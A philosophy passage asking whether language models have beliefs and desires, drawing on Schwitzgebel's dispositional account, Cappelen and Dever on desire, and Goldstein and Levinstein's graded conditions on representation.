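The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats belief as fitting a certain pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to go there when she wants one and to infer that she needn't buy any, and she would feel surprised to find the fridge empty. A language model might fit the parts of the pattern that concern action and inference, but nobody knows whether it feels anything. The term "belief*" can stand for a state that fits the action and inference parts, leaving aside conscious experience. If the inferences have to take place inside the system, belief* requires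 more than quasi-belief, because a machine that looked up its answers would behave in the right way without inferring anything.

Both Schwitzgebel's account and the four conditions allow belief to come in degrees. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever treat desire similarly, listing its typical features and asking whether a system has enough of them. Someone who desires a thing tends to act to get it, notice information about it, think it good and take pleasure in the prospect of it. A coding agent plausibly has the first two features, but it is much less clear that it has the last.

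Graded accounts set aside the question of where belief begins. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of their conditions on representation to some degree, and say that language models satisfy them to a higher degree. But these degrees don't form a single scale. A large language model may be more accurate than a dog about capital cities and worse at keeping a stable goal for an afternoon, so ranking the two as believers requires deciding how much each ability counts.
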